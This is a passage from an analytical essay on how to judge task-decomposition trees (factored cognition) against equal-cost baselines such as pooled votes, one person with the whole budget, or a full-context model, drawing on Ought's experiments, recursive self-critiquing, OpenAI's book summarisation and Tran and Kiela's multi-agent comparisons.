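The comparison between depth 1 and depth 2 is the real test of decomposition, but depth 2 used four and a half times as many judgments and more preparation by experts. Even so, the judges accepted only one more true claim and one fewer false claim at depth 2. Ought says it can't tell from the results whether the two depths differ significantly, and the accuracies also depend on the choice of percentile and threshold.

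Two other features of the experiment favoured depth 2. Ought told its experts to write claims that a depth-2 tree would support best. Also, depth-2 judges who weighed a root claim against its subclaims saw up to 600 characters, while depth-1 judges saw up to 400. Ought lists both as methodological flaws, but adds that some of the extra characters were template text with no new information.

### Would more votes have closed the gap?

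An equal-cost version of the experiment would have collected about 32 judgments per claim at depth 1 as well. The extra judgments could have helped or made little difference. Ought's judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and more votes usually help when errors are scattered like that. But some of the quotes would have misled almost anyone. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the reviewer called the characters "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats", meaning immature adults. Their age was clear from the rest of the review but not from any short quote. Another 25 judges with the same two quotes would probably have made the same mistake.

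Deeper trees can still have this problem. In another case, the subclaims said that a film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread despite a ban in China. The root claim said that the reviewer was glad the film's political statement had spread, but the reviewer valued its artistic treatment of history. Judges missed the gap between the subclaims and the root claim, and the expert who wrote rebuttals couldn't point it out, because rebuttals had to be quotes from the review.

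Ought published every judgment, so a partial check is possible without new participants. An analyst could draw seven judgments at random from each depth-2 tree, score the tree on those alone and repeat the draw many times. That would leave fewer than two judgments per step. The analyst would also have to reset the percentile rule, because a rule that relies on the lowest judgment behaves very differently with two judges than with eight. If depth 2 still did better, extra judgments would no longer be a good explanation for its advantage, although the check would not account for the experts' additional work.

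A stronger pooled baseline would use no experts, so nobody would choose evidence to support a particular side. Each of 32 judges could receive the root claim and a different 400-character excerpt from the review. Together, the excerpts would cover a 5,000-character review about two and a half times. Many judges would see nothing relevant and answer 50%, so a simple majority vote would waste much of the information. Giving more weight to confident judges might work better. If expert-built trees did no better than this baseline, the subclaims and selected quotes would be adding very little.

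### The reader who was missing

The most obvious comparison is with someone who reads the whole review. At 5,000 characters, it is about 850 words and takes perhaps four minutes to read. The judges of one depth-2 tree together read up to about 14,000 characters of quotes and subclaims, nearly three times the length of the review. At two minutes per judgment, they work for an hour in total. With the same total time, ten people could each have spent six minutes with the full text and then voted.

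Other experiments have given judges the source text. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) compared judges who read arguments for both possible answers with judges who read none. Both groups had limited time with the passage. In a pilot, high-performing judges who had already read the arguments took a median of 117 seconds to make their judgment with access to the passage. The main result was that the arguments didn't help. A tree of quotes and subclaims could also fail to help, and Ought's design couldn't have detected this.

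The natural reply is that Ought wasn't testing efficiency. In *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, Evans (2020) states the research question as what groups of people can accomplish when each has only minimal context. The short review stood in for material that no judge could read in full, and Ought hoped eventually to evaluate claims about whole collections of books. Letting someone read the review would remove the difficulty the experiment was meant to study.

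This reply is fair, since it would be silly to reject the method because reading 850 words is quicker. But a few independent readers would still have been useful for showing how many of the claims were clear enough for anyone to judge. If they had agreed with the experts on only 85% of claims, the trees' accuracy of 0.69 would look considerably better than it does against a perfect score.

The reply also does not explain the unequal number of judgments. Judges at depth 1 had minimal context too, so Ought could have used the same number of judgments at both depths without showing anyone more of the review. A study of limited context can ignore the reader's efficiency, but it still has to show whether a gain came from the extra level of the tree or from the extra judgments.

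### Matching human effort against a vote

Experimenters have made this kind of match for other ways of organising people. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) recruited 32 people with bachelor's degrees to answer multiple-choice questions from Chinese examinations. Each of the five tests had 64 questions, with a limit of 20 minutes per question at each stage. Some participants answered a question directly and explained their reasoning. Others wrote a critique, which meant reading two such responses and giving their own answer. Still others read two responses and two critiques before answering, which the researchers call critique of critique.

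A critique of critique uses two responses, two critiques and the final judgment, so Wen and colleagues compared it with a majority vote of five responses. They also compared it with a vote among critiques at the same level of effort. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | One response | Vote of five responses | Vote among critiques, equal effort | Critique of critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
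| English reading | 49.1 | 55.8 | 60.8 | 60.9 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 81.8 | 86.6 | 90.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 79.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Figure reasoning | 65.0 | 78.1 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| Civil service examination | 69.7 | 83.6 | 84.9 | 85.9 |

Critique of critique produced an average gain of 16 percentage points over one unassisted person, but voting produced more than 11 of those points with the same effort. The advantage over voting averages 4.5 points, or about three questions out of 64, and on figure reasoning it is a single question. An experimenter using only the unassisted baseline would have credited the structure with more than three times the gain it showed over a vote.

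The recorded times suggest that matching the methods by pieces of work was fair, since critiques did not take much longer than responses. In mathematics, the five pieces behind a critique of critique took about 74 minutes, and five responses took about 73. In Chinese reading, the figures were 74 and 89 minutes, so the vote used more labour. The match in labour slightly favoured voting on four of the five tests.

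The advantage over a vote of responses therefore seems to come at least partly from the structure. A vote counts a well-reasoned answer and a careless one equally, whereas a critic can read both explanations and side with the better one, or reject both. Wen and colleagues checked whether the later participants were merely following the majority of the answers they saw. In mathematics, that policy would have scored 81%, well below the participants' 91%.

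The benefit of adding the second layer of critique is less clear. A vote among critiques came within 0.2 points of critique of critique on both reading tests, and the average difference over all five tests was 1.6 points. The researchers tried a third layer on two tests, matching it with seven responses, and it did better. It scored 67.2% in English reading, compared with 63.3% for the best vote of equal effort, and 93.8% in mathematics, compared with 91.2%.

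These participants saw the whole question and everything earlier participants had written about it. The experiment therefore supports building on other people's work, but provides little evidence about isolated workers who each see a fragment. When Wen and colleagues replaced people with language models, later workers also depended heavily on the quality of the responses they received. If both responses were wrong, Qwen2.5 14B, a small model from 2024, recovered the right answer only 1.1% of the time. A worker near the top of a tree who receives two wrong sub-answers, and can't see the material behind them, has even less chance of noticing the errors.

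Experiments can also match conditions by money spent. In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk five cents per task to decide whether a sentence implied that a person had lived in a certain place. In their method, some workers justified their answers, and others reconsidered after reading an opposing argument. At 40 cents per question, enough for eight plain votes, the method was right 77% of the time, compared with 64% for a vote that weighted workers by estimated reliability. The method's best result was 84%. Plain voting stopped improving after three or four workers, and even the weighted vote never passed 65%.

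That plateau is partly due to the choice of questions. Drapeau and colleagues picked 20 sentences from those earlier workers had found hardest, where a majority is likely to be wrong. The 77% and 84% also come from a version that kept only workers who wrote relatively complex explanations. Without this filter, the method only matched voting at 30 cents per question. The budget included the answering, justifying and reconsidering tasks but not the cost of training and screening the workers, so the comparison was somewhat less equal than it looks.

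*Cicero* (2018), a follow-up system, let workers who disagreed discuss the question live. This raised individual accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for reading a single counterargument. But *Cicero* paid workers 50 cents for taking part in a discussion and five cents for reconsidering an answer. Its experimenters attribute much of the higher cost to the time workers spent waiting for each other. The 50 cents paid for one place in a discussion could have bought ten more plain answers, though these might not have helped on questions that confuse most workers.

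Some tasks have no fixed set of answers to vote on. In *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes*, Little, Chilton and colleagues (2010) gave six workers the same image to describe, either separately or by improving on the best description so far. Other workers compared the descriptions and picked the best. Over 30 images, the improved descriptions earned an average rating of 7.9 out of 10, against 7.4 for the independent ones, and workers spent about the same time on each. But when the task was to name a company, the independent workers produced the best-rated name for four of six companies, even though their names were rated lower on average. Workers who saw earlier suggestions tended to produce variations on them, while those working alone produced a wider range of good and bad ideas. A pooled baseline benefits from that variety if someone can recognise the best answer,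 so for open-ended questions the experimenter should spend part of the baseline's budget on choosing among the answers.

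## Comparing the tree with one person who has the whole budget

A pooled baseline keeps the node limit, so it can't show how much the limit itself hurts performance. The solo baseline removes the limit and gives one person the tree's whole budget to use without a break. For the school trip, one person gets the original question and 60 minutes to answer it, and can't delegate.

She would probably do better than the tree. The four workers at the bottom level spend 40 minutes looking up facts. The other 20 minutes go to writing sub-questions and combining answers, and she can skip much of that work. She can also change her plan as she learns. Once she knows that the train costs $3,600 and one coach costs $700, she can see that more than five coaches would cost more than the train. Five coaches would have to seat 80 pupils each, and no standard coach is that big, so she doesn't need to look up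 the number of seats. In the tree, a worker spends ten minutes looking up that number because he can't know that it no longer matters.

A tree that does worse than the solo baseline may still be worth building. One commenter on *Solving Math Problems by Relay* explains that it is much easier to collect training data on what people do in ten minutes than on what they do in ten years, and oversight researchers want to build capable systems out of such short pieces. But if splitting up the work wastes most of the effort, developers will have strong reasons to train their systems some other way.

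The solo baseline needs a large budget because each attempt can use as much as the whole tree. It is also possible only for small trees, since one person would need about 125 years to complete the three-level version of Ought's thought experiment.

### More time or more skill

The person working alone can be an expert in the subject or the same kind of worker as those in the tree. Using the same kind of worker isolates the effect of decomposition, because only the arrangement of the work changes. Ideally, the experimenter recruits everyone from one pool and randomly assigns each person to work alone or in a tree.

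Comparing a tree of ordinary workers with an expert who has the whole budget changes the worker's skill as well as how the work is divided. Suppose that trees of ordinary workers answer 70% of questions correctly, ordinary workers with the whole budget answer 80%, and experts with the whole budget answer 95%. Of the 25-point gap between the trees and the experts, 10 points come from splitting the work and 15 from the experts' additional knowledge. An experimenter who ran only the trees and the experts would attribute the whole gap to decomposition.

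The expert is still the right comparison for someone who has a question and money to spend, because they would otherwise hire one. Matching an expert is also a demanding test of the factored cognition hypothesis. If a tree of ordinary people did so, it would have replaced years of accumulated skill with many short pieces of work, which would be remarkable even if the tree cost several times as much.

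### Do an expert's years of study count?

An expert who answers in one hour may have studied for ten years first, so it seems unfair to count all the time spent in the tree but only that one hour for the expert.

The problem does not arise when both sides use the same kind of worker, because their education is the same. It also mostly goes away when the budget is measured in money. An expert's higher fee partly covers the cost of training, so adding the cost of a degree would count some of it twice.

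If the budget is measured in hours, the comparison needs an explicit rule for counting training, and the formula for one-off costs works here. An expert who trains for 6,000 hours and then answers 30,000 questions over a career has trained for 12 minutes per question, a modest addition to an hour's work. The comparison would also have to count a share of the training of the tree's workers.

The harder case is knowledge that someone acquires for one question. A reader who has spent 60 hours on the first half of a mathematics textbook might solve a problem from the middle of the book in one more hour. A tree of people who have never opened the book has to rebuild the same concepts from ten-minute pieces, and no worker stays long enough to absorb them. If the reader studied only to solve this problem, she used 61 hours, and the tree should receive 61 hours too. If she solves 100 such problems,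 her average falls to 1.6 hours per problem, and the tree should then be allowed to store and reuse its explanations of the early chapters.

The sensible rule therefore leaves out general education, counts any study the question required, and divides the hours of that study among the questions it helped answer. But no accounting rule can make the comparison with an expert a clean test of decomposition, because the people differ even when the hours match.

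### What continuous work saves

Someone who works alone remembers what she has already tried, gets faster with practice and never has to explain her progress to a stranger. *Chain Reactions* (Cai, Iqbal and Teevan, 2016) gives some evidence for the effect of practice. In its experiments, people doing series of small writing tasks completed simple ones faster after a task of the same type. A tree can keep some of this advantage if the same worker does many similar nodes, such as looking up rail fares for different trips, but not if each worker does one node and leaves.

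In software, *Crowdsourced Behavior-Driven Development* (2019) attributes lost productivity to the time contributors spend building a shared understanding of the program and resolving conflicts. It proposes largely self-contained microtasks, but gives the tests and the code for a piece of behaviour to the same worker so that two people don't have to resolve disagreements. In effect, this merges two nodes that a stricter decomposition would separate. *Engineering Crowdsourced Stream Processing Systems* (2013) also recommends simple sub-tasks in general, but notes that bundling a few can reduce the time people lose switching between them.

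The same work also gives speed as a reason to split tasks, separate from any improvement in thinking. More people have the skills for a simple task, so someone starts it sooner, and working in parallel saves more time. In the school-trip tree, the answer arrives after 23 minutes, sooner than it would from one person who needs the full hour.

A tree also leaves a record, so anyone can check that eight coaches at $700 cost $5,600 without repeating the search for the price. A person working alone can keep notes, but she doesn't need to write down the steps she does in her head, and those may be the ones that went wrong. A comparison of accuracy and cost doesn't measure this benefit, so an experimenter who cares about it has to measure it separately, for instance by timing how long a checker takes to find a planted mistake.

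### Ought's relay experiment

Ought came closest to a solo comparison in its relay experiment, which ran from September to November 2018. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require some insight and a working program. One of the simpler problems is to count the ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received only the problem and had ten minutes to make notes in a shared document and write code in a shared editor. Then a new player took over the notes and code, and the relay continued until someone computed an answer that the website confirmed.

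The 103 volunteer programmers started 40 problems, worked for a total of 48 hours and solved four. That is 288 turns, or an average of about seven turns and 72 minutes per problem. Ought estimated that one of its players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem alone, so the average chain had roughly as much time as one player might need. But the turns were unevenly spread. Only 25 of the 40 chains had more than five players, and the longest had 41, which took up a seventh of all the turns.

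A relay is a chain rather than a decomposition tree. Every player could see the original problem and all the earlier notes. Only one person worked on a problem at a time, so solving it took at least as long as the total time the players spent on it. Players could set self-contained sub-tasks for their successors, but the software did not require it. Ought's later experiments with Mosaic isolated the workers, and *Solving Math Problems by Relay* accepts that the relay becomes less relevant if isolation proves important.

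The main overhead was catching up on earlier work. One player recalled opening ten-page documents with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the whole ten minutes to read the problem and the earlier attempts. Players began to mark their notes with square brackets and strikethrough to show others what to read and ignore. On one problem, about prime numbers in geometric sequences, players spent several turns tidying the document and writing out the next steps.

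A little arithmetic shows how quickly this adds up. If each turn lasts *L* minutes and the player needs *h* of them to catch up, only L − h minutes move the problem forward, and the relay takes

L / (L − h)

times as long as uninterrupted work. With ten-minute turns, four minutes of catching up makes the relay about 1.7 times as long, and eight minutes makes it five times as long. If catching up takes the full ten minutes, the relay never finishes, however many players join.

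In the longest chain, 41 players spent almost seven hours in total on a problem called Pandigital Step Numbers, at least four and a half times as long as Ought thought any of these problems would take one person. They made substantial progress, but one line of the code still contained a bug when the last player finished. To find the bug, a player had to understand both the problem and a fairly large program, which required a turn longer than ten minutes, so extra turns were little help.

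The player who complained about long documents also reported making the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step. For one problem about primes, that step was to write a fast test of whether a number is prime, which took about ten minutes and required no understanding of the rest of the problem. The factored cognition hypothesis needs self-contained sub-tasks like this one, but finding a bug was harder to divide into them.

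### Relay time against solo time

Ought published the total relay time for ten of the 40 problems alongside its estimates of the solo time. Dividing the relay time by the solo estimate gives a rough measure of the overhead. The table shows how many problems the relays had solved within a given multiple of the solo estimate.

| Relay time as a multiple of estimated solo time | Problems solved, out of ten |
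|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1 |
| 1.7 | 3 |
| 4 solved by 2.4 | 4 |

The relays had therefore solved none of the ten within the time estimated for a soloist. A soloist might not have solved all ten in that time either. If the estimates are typical times, perhaps half of soloists would still be working when the time ran out. By the formula above, the multiples from 1.2 to 2.4 correspond to losing about two to six minutes of each turn, if catching up was the only loss. That fits the players' descriptions, though relays that lost more time may be the ones that failed.

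The multiples in the table depend heavily on Ought's estimates of solo time, because nobody timed a person working alone on these problems. If soloists would have needed 50% longer than Ought guessed, the multiples become 0.7, 0.8, 1.1 and 1.6, and one relay would have been faster than a soloist.

A relay that stopped without an answer might have found one with more turns, so its total time is only a lower bound on the time a solution would take. On a problem called Empty Chairs, seven people made significant progress, but together they had just 70 minutes, which could be less than one person would need. Counting such a relay as a failure at 2.4 times the solo estimate assumes that the time it never used would not have helped. The four out of ten in the bottom row is therefore a minimum for these ten problems.

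The choice of problems biases the comparison in the opposite direction. Since the players solved only four problems in all, the ten in the table must include every success and just six of the 36 failures. The players solved 10% of all 40 problems, although many of the 30 not in the table may have received very few turns. In any case, there are too few problems to estimate an overhead factor precisely.

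The line between solved and unsolved is a little arbitrary. On A Scoop of Blancmange, 13 attempts led to an answer that was off by about one part in a hundred million, and Ought counted the problem as unsolved. By contrast, the players on Prize Strings built quickly on each other's work and had the correct answer after three attempts.

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* opens by saying that the relay was less efficient than one person working alone, but its discussion concludes only that relays of inexperienced players are "probably less efficient" on Project Euler problems. According to its table, solo and relay times can't be directly compared because most of the relays never finished. Experienced players might develop better ways to split problems and coordinate. In a reply to readers, the project's leader added that the difficulty could have come from the choice of problems, the makeup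 of the teams or the software.

This caution is right about relays in general, but a solo group would have removed much of the doubt about this one. Ought had 103 programmers and could have asked some of them to solve the same problems alone. At up to 90 minutes each, ten problems would have taken at most 15 hours, less than a third of the labour that went into the relays. The result would still have applied only to beginners, but the solo times would have been measured.

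### Splitting a task without changing the worker

The relay changed both the length of a turn and the person doing the work. In *Break It Down*, Cheng, Teevan and colleagues (2015) kept the person the same by having each of 110 people do a short task both whole and in pieces. Forty-two added up ten prices on a receipt, 28 sorted seven lines of numbers, and 40 transcribed about 30 seconds of an audiobook. In the split versions, people added one price at a time to a running total, compared the lines in pairs, or transcribed the recording in five short parts.

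Overall, the split tasks took longer but produced fewer errors. For the receipts, the paper's text gives the extra time as about 42 seconds, while its regression table gives 19. The undivided task took about 55 seconds, so splitting made it 1.3 to 1.8 times as long. The estimated error rate fell from about 10% to 5%. People spent much of the extra time typing, because they had to enter a running total after every price instead of one sum at the end.

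The receipt result is not an equal-cost comparison, because Cheng and colleagues did not give people doing the whole task an extra 42 seconds to match the split version. Someone who adds up a receipt in 55 seconds could use that time to go over most of it again, and might catch as many mistakes as the split version prevented.

Transcription is better evidence for splitting, because the split version again had fewer errors but did not take significantly longer. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people given the whole recording were already dividing it themselves. They started, paused or stopped it a median of 5.3 times, compared with 10.2 in the split version, which required at least ten. A good decomposition may add almost no time if it follows the way people would naturally divide the work.

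A solo baseline measured in a quiet laboratory may make continuous work look better than it would in an ordinary office, where people are interrupted. In some trials, people had to stop and solve a small addition problem eight times, roughly ten seconds apart. The interruptions significantly slowed those adding up a whole receipt, even excluding the time spent on the interruptions themselves. They seemed to make little difference to the split tasks, although the statistical evidence for that contrast was weak.

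These gains come from much easier conditions than a decomposition tree provides. The researchers split the tasks in advance, and the same person did every piece, so nobody had to catch up on a stranger's work. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the benefits might grow with larger tasks, but the relay experiment gives a reason to doubt that for tasks where each new worker has a lot to catch up on.

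Another crowd experiment shows how splitting a task can look better than it is. In *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (2025), workers first decided whether a sentence from a user's review concerned the quality of a piece of software, and then which quality it concerned. They were right 63% of the time at the first step and 72% at the second, compared with 55% on what appears to be the undivided version of the task. But for a sentence about quality, workers have to get both steps right, which happens 0.63 × 0.72, or 45%, of the time if the errors are independent. A sentence that isn't about quality needs only the first step, so the accuracy of the whole sequence should fall between 45% and 63%. Since 55% is within that range, the split version may have been better or worse than the undivided one.

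Designers have since applied these methods to language models. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) reviews 107 papers to map the design choices for chains of people or model calls. The savings from continuity don't transfer as directly, because a model doesn't improve with practice from one call to the next.

### Human time in book summarisation

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) used a decomposition tree to save human labour on a much larger task. They trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole books, mostly novels. A program cut each book into short passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of about ten to thirteen of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the book.

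The model learned from summaries people wrote and from their choices between pairs of model summaries. Reading a full book took a person over 12 hours on average, and writing the summary took over an hour more. Together, these took more than 50 times as long as a single summarisation task in the tree. In the time people spent on 100,000 judgments and written examples, they could have read and summarised at most 2,000 full books.

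The fiftyfold saving comes from comparing a whole book with one node. Models had already filled in everything below that node, and Wu and colleagues say that using people for the whole tree would have been prohibitively expensive. The expense can be estimated from their figures. An average book had about 200 passages, 20 summaries at the next level and perhaps four more above those. A passage took 2.5 minutes to read and four to summarise, and summaries in general took ten to 15 minutes each.

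| Work | One reader | Tree with a person at every node |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the book | Over 12 hours | About 8 hours |
| Summarising the passages | None | About 13 hours |
| Combining summaries | None | 4 to 6 hours |
| Writing the final summary | Over 1 hour | Included above |
| Total | Over 13 hours | 26 to 28 hours |

An all-human tree would therefore use about twice as much labour as one reader. This estimate is rough, because the reading times come from different sets of books. It may also understate the tree's labour, since people often summarised the opening passages in one sitting and already knew what had come before. Almost all the extra labour is writing, because the tree's workers have to write 200 summaries, while a single reader can remember the story over 12 hours of reading.

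If all the passages could be summarised in parallel, the final summary would be ready in under an hour. Wu and colleagues gave up much of that speed to preserve the story's continuity by also giving each node the earlier summaries from the same level. A worker on the tenth passage would therefore have to wait for the first nine.

Once trained, the model needed no human labour to summarise a new book, which saved 13 hours per book. If its summaries were as good as a person's, this would make up for the time spent on training labels after about 2,000 books. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six out of seven and over 15% scored five, but on average they were significantly worse than summaries written by people.

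OpenAI's account of the project, *summarizing books*, also lists as an advantage of decomposition that it makes the summary-writing process easier to trace. Someone who doubts a statement in the final summary can follow it down the tree to a passage in the book. But raters compared each summary only with the text the model had received, which above the bottom level was other summaries. A mistake lower down could therefore pass every later check, and summaries of full books scored lower than any of the individual steps.

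Some mistakes began at the bottom of the tree because a passage was too short to interpret. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for another's hand, and the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues considered letting people and models return to the original text when a summary was confusing, but their models could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, far less than a chapter of many novels.

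## Comparing the tree with a model that sees everything

Some models now accept prompts of more than 200,000 tokens, which is enough for many novels, so an experimenter no longer has to divide a book as OpenAI did. In the full-context baseline, one model gets all the material and may use the tree's whole budget. This is the model equivalent of the solo baseline for people, and it is much cheaper to run.

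### A fair version of the baseline

A fair comparison uses the same model on both sides and gives the full-context model everything that any node can read, including search tools. It also matches the number of tokens each side actually uses. Suppose each of the seven nodes in the school-trip tree is a model call. The four at the bottom each read a 3,000-token price list, the three above them each read 500 tokens of questions and answers, and every node writes 500 tokens. The tree uses 17,000 tokens in total. A full-context model with the same total uses 12,000 to read all four price lists, which leaves 5,000 for reasoning and the answer. The tree writes only 3,500 because it uses the other 1,500 to read its own messages.

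If a model stops long before it has used its 5,000 tokens, the experimenter can use the rest for more attempts and take a vote. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) cites a comparison by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which automatically designed teams of models mostly did worse than a vote over five answers from one model, at up to ten times the cost.

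The tree and the single model also need equally careful prompts. Tran and Kiela tried a second prompt for their single model, which told it to look for ambiguities and weigh several interpretations before answering. With a budget of 100 thinking tokens, this raised Gemini 2.5 Flash from 26.3% to 35.2% on one set of questions. With 500 tokens, it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro from 60.0% to 45.0% on another. Many published differences between trees and single models are smaller than these changes. The software around a model also matters. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (Gu, 2026) cites research in which better-designed tools substantially improved a coding agent's accuracy without a change of model. If an experimenter spends much more time refining the tree than the baseline, the measured difference partly reflects that extra effort.

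### The data processing argument

Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason to expect the full-context model to perform better. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single model can see, and *M* the messages that workers pass on when several share the job. The mutual information I(Y; C) measures, in bits, how much knowing *C* reduces uncertainty about *Y*.

The workers write *M* from *C*, so *M* depends on the answer only through *C*. A standard theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, covers this situation. Processing data can lose information about the answer but can't add any, so

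I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

Tran and Kiela then turn this statement about information into one about errors. Suppose that someone has a rule for guessing the answer from the messages. Anyone who holds *C* can write the same messages, apply the same rule and be wrong equally often. They may also find a better rule that uses details missing from the messages. If P(X) is the lowest error rate that any rule can achieve by looking only at *X*, then

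P(C) ≤ P(M).

In the school-trip example, suppose that the coach and the train are equally likely to be cheaper and that the price lists show which one is. The lists then carry one bit of information about the answer, and an ideal reader is never wrong. If a message based on the lists is right about the cheaper option 90% of the time, it carries only about 0.53 bits. Someone who sees only the message will be wrong at least 10% of the time, and a deeper tree can lose more information at every level.

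The proof requires that the workers have no source of information that the single model lacks. If one worker runs a web search that the single model never runs, the result can appear in *M* but not in *C*. Equal access to search tools doesn't remove this problem, because the workers and the single model may search for different things.

A more serious limit is that P(C) describes an ideal reader, whereas real models use long texts badly. Gu notes that their attention dilutes over long inputs and that they often favour evidence at the start or end over evidence in the middle. Tran and Kiela allow for this by replacing *C* with *C′*, a degraded version that represents what the model effectively takes in. The theorem guarantees that *M* carries no more information than *C*, but *M* may well carry more than *C′*. Twenty nodes that each read five pages could therefore beat one model that reads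 all hundred.

The derivation also contains no budget, although Tran and Kiela present it as an argument about fixed budgets. An ideal reader needs no reasoning tokens, because it goes straight from the material to the best possible answer. A real model has to work the answer out, even if the material contains all the information it needs. Factored cognition is mainly the claim that dividing this work into small pieces will make the information easier to use. Nobody expects the sub-answers in a tree to contain more information than the sources.

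### An early test with GPT-3

An experiment by EleutherAI, an open research group, shows how far a model can be from the ideal reader. GPT-3 had to evaluate arithmetic expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. Each expression determines its value, so no message could add information. In the direct condition, the prompt gave ten solved examples, and GPT-3 had to give the value at once. In the multistep condition, the examples showed every step, and GPT-3 could write out its own steps before answering.

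The multistep answers were longer, and a model like GPT-3 does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so the extra computation alone might have explained any improvement. To control for this, EleutherAI ran a padded condition, inserting spaces before the equals sign until the direct prompts were as long as the multistep ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Depth of nesting | Multistep | Direct | Direct with padding |
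|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.4 | 15.4 | 13.9 |
| 2 | 39.5 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 17.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

Padding made GPT-3 slightly worse, so the multistep gain must have come from what the model wrote in the extra tokens. But padding is a weak equal-cost baseline because it matches the length of the text without letting the model record an intermediate result, and GPT-3 had probably never learned to use blank spaces for calculation.

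In the multistep condition, one model saw the whole expression and all its earlier steps in a single context, so this was not a tree of isolated nodes either. A current model that reasons before answering works in much the same way, so the multistep condition, which won in EleutherAI's experiment, is now the full-context baseline.

EleutherAI also ran a branching test that looks more like a decomposition tree. It defined a function *h* through two values of *g*, and *g* through two values of *f*, so computing *h* once takes seven evaluations, arranged like the school-trip tree. Separate calls to GPT-3 listed the values needed and then combined them. This method was right 22.0% of the time at depth 1 and 0.9% at depth 3, compared with 2.8% and zero for direct answers. EleutherAI did not test letting the model write out all the steps in one call, so the result doesn't show whether separate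 calls had any advantage over one long call.

Written steps help only if the model can do each of them. GPT-3 scored between 20.8% and 22.5% on word problems from MathQA, whether or not its prompt included worked solutions. The questions are multiple choice with five options, so guessing would have scored 20%. EleutherAI suggests that the solutions still left large conceptual leaps between steps.

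### Tran and Kiela's experiment

Tran and Kiela tested their prediction on FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require a chain of facts, using only the four-link questions from MuSiQue. Their published prompts contain the question but no source documents, so the models seem to have answered from memory, with a "full context" of little more than a sentence or two. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether one line of reasoning beats several, but it barely tests how models read long texts.

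The single model could spend the whole thinking budget in one call. Five kinds of team had to divide the same budget:

- Sequential: a planner wrote an ordered list of steps, and each worker built on the earlier outputs.
- Subtasks: a planner split the question into independent parts, which workers answered in parallel.
- Roles: two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all worked on the whole question.
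- Debate: two models answered and then criticised each other's answers.
- Ensemble: several workers answered independently, and a judge picked one answer.

The subtask team is closest to a decomposition tree, and the ensemble is close to a pooled baseline. Tran and Kiela ran every system with Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over the four models and both question sets.

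| System | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.290 | 0.390 | 0.418 | 0.426 |
| Debate | 0.370 | 0.380 | 0.388 | 0.420 |
| Roles | 0.363 | 0.365 | 0.381 | 0.423 |
| Sequential | 0.364 | 0.376 | 0.379 | 0.387 |
| Subtasks | 0.322 | 0.342 | 0.369 | 0.399 |
| Ensemble | 0.280 | 0.310 | 0.333 | 0.420 |

At 100 tokens, four of the five teams beat the single model, and debate led by eight points. Tran and Kiela discount this budget because it is too small for useful reasoning. Unequal token use is another reason to discount it. Debate led by only about two points on the two open models, where both sides used 100 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for 60% of debate's total advantage, and with that model the debaters used nearly four times as many thinking tokens as the single model, probably because of Google's minimum per call.

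The single model had the highest average at every budget of 500 tokens or more. Its lead over the best team was one point at 500 tokens, three at 1,000 and less than one at 10,000. The teams that came close also used more thinking tokens within the same limit. On FRAMES with the DeepSeek model and a limit of 10,000 tokens, the role team used an average of 2,627 thinking tokens and scored 45.0%, while the single model used 960 and scored 45.6%.

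Tran and Kiela conclude that the single model was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget above 100 tokens. This holds for the averages but is too strong for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On FRAMES at 500 tokens, the single model scored 60.0% and debate 66.0%, and their confidence intervals don't overlap. The intervals also need some caution, because the one published for debate on MuSiQue at 10,000 tokens runs from 46.1% to 47.7% and so excludes the reported score of 45.8%. A gap of a point or two in these results is best treated as a tie.

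The evidence against the sequential team is stronger, because Tran and Kiela also report how often each system was right when the other was wrong. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, the single model and the team were both right on 265 of 1,175 MuSiQue questions and both wrong on 714. Only the single model was right on 124, and only the team on 72. Two equally good systems would produce a split as uneven as 124 to 72 less than once in a thousand experiments.

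The team explored more widely, naming about twice as many people, places and other entities in its reasoning. This helped on the 72 questions that only the team got right, where the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning for 42% of questions and in the single model's for only 12.5%. But the team also went off topic more often. In 23 of the 124 cases where only the single model was right, the team had written down the correct answer but didn't return it. A person reading all the notes might recover such an answer, but Tran and Kiela told the last worker to return a final answer without trying to solve the question.

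They also tested what happens when the single model can't use its context well. Using Qwen3-30B and 1,000 tokens, they replaced some of the words in its reasoning with random ones before it wrote its answer. With 30% of the words replaced, the single model led the sequential team 24.3% to 21.7%. With 70% replaced, the team led 22.5% to 20.0%. Blanking out words produced a similar but smaller reversal. With irrelevant sentences, the single model stayed ahead throughout.

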